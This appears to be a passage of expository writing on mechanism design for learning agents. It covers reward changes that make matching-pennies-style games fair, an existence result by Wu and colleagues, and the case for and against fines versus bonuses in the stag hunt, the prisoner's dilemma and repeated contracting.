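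Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The second pays the first 2 if both choose heads and 1 if both choose tails, and the first pays the second 1 if they differ. The game favours the first player, who earns an average of 0.2 per round in equilibrium. The cheapest way to make it fair, so that the only equilibrium is for each player to toss a fair coin, is to reduce the payment for two heads from 2 to 1. This moves 1 from the first player to the second whenever both choose heads, so the designer only redistributes money. A designer limited to bonuses could still make the coin tosses an equilibrium by paying the first player 1 for two tails and the second player 1 for two heads, but this would cost the designer an average of 0.5 per round for as long as they played.

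For a one-step game, Wu and colleagues prove that a suitable modification exists exactly when both players' target strategies use the same number of actions and the desired range contains a value strictly between −b and b. Their algorithm first finds the smallest change to the rewards that makes each player indifferent between its target actions and worse off with any other. It then adds a small random change to the rewards to remove any additional equilibria. The method also works for Markov games with several steps.

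Learners may not converge to an equilibrium even when it is unique. In matching pennies, natural policy gradient learners cycle around the only equilibrium, in which each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. A designer who wants them to reach it may therefore still have to steer them after changing the rewards.

### Objections to fines

The strongest argument against fines is that they let the designer impose losses on agents who cannot leave. With non-negative payments, an agent with vanishing regret earns a long-run average of at least what it could have guaranteed itself in the original game, because it could have used its safest strategy throughout and the payments could only have added to the result. In the stag hunt this guarantee is 2, the least that gathering can earn. With fines, a designer could make one agent hunt alone for 0 in every round while the other gathers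 for 4.

Requiring designer rewards to be non-negative provides only a modest guarantee. A designer who can only add rewards can still move two agents from hunting together, where each gets 5, to gathering together, where each gets 2, and doesn't have to keep rewarding them to hold them there.

Fines can also give the designer a reason to keep agents at a bad outcome. A fine of 1.9 for joint gathering leaves each gatherer with 0.1, which is better than the 0 from hunting alone. Two agents who start out gathering would therefore continue, and the designer would collect 3.8 per round indefinitely. Returning the revenue to the agents in equal shares, whatever each does, would remove this incentive.

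Steering agents without fines is expensive when the target is not an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine for defecting brings about cooperation at no cost to the designer, while bonuses cost 4 in every round. The fine does little harm, since the players each earn 3 instead of 1 once they cooperate. But when the target makes an agent worse off, as hunting alone does, a fine saves the designer money only because the agent bears the loss.

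In a long relationship, a principal can sometimes imitate fines by reducing later payments. Linear contracts, which give the agent a fixed share of the outcome, can require negative payments. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) describes a 2013 result by Sylvain Chassang showing that a principal can pay the same total over many rounds without making any negative payments. *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (2024) uses a similar "debt scheme" with several agents.

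These schemes suit agents who plan ahead and care about what they will owe. A Markovian agent responds only to its current policy and rewards. If the designer deducts an old debt from the agent's next payment whatever the agent does, the deduction does not change the agent's advantages, so the agent learns nothing from the penalty.
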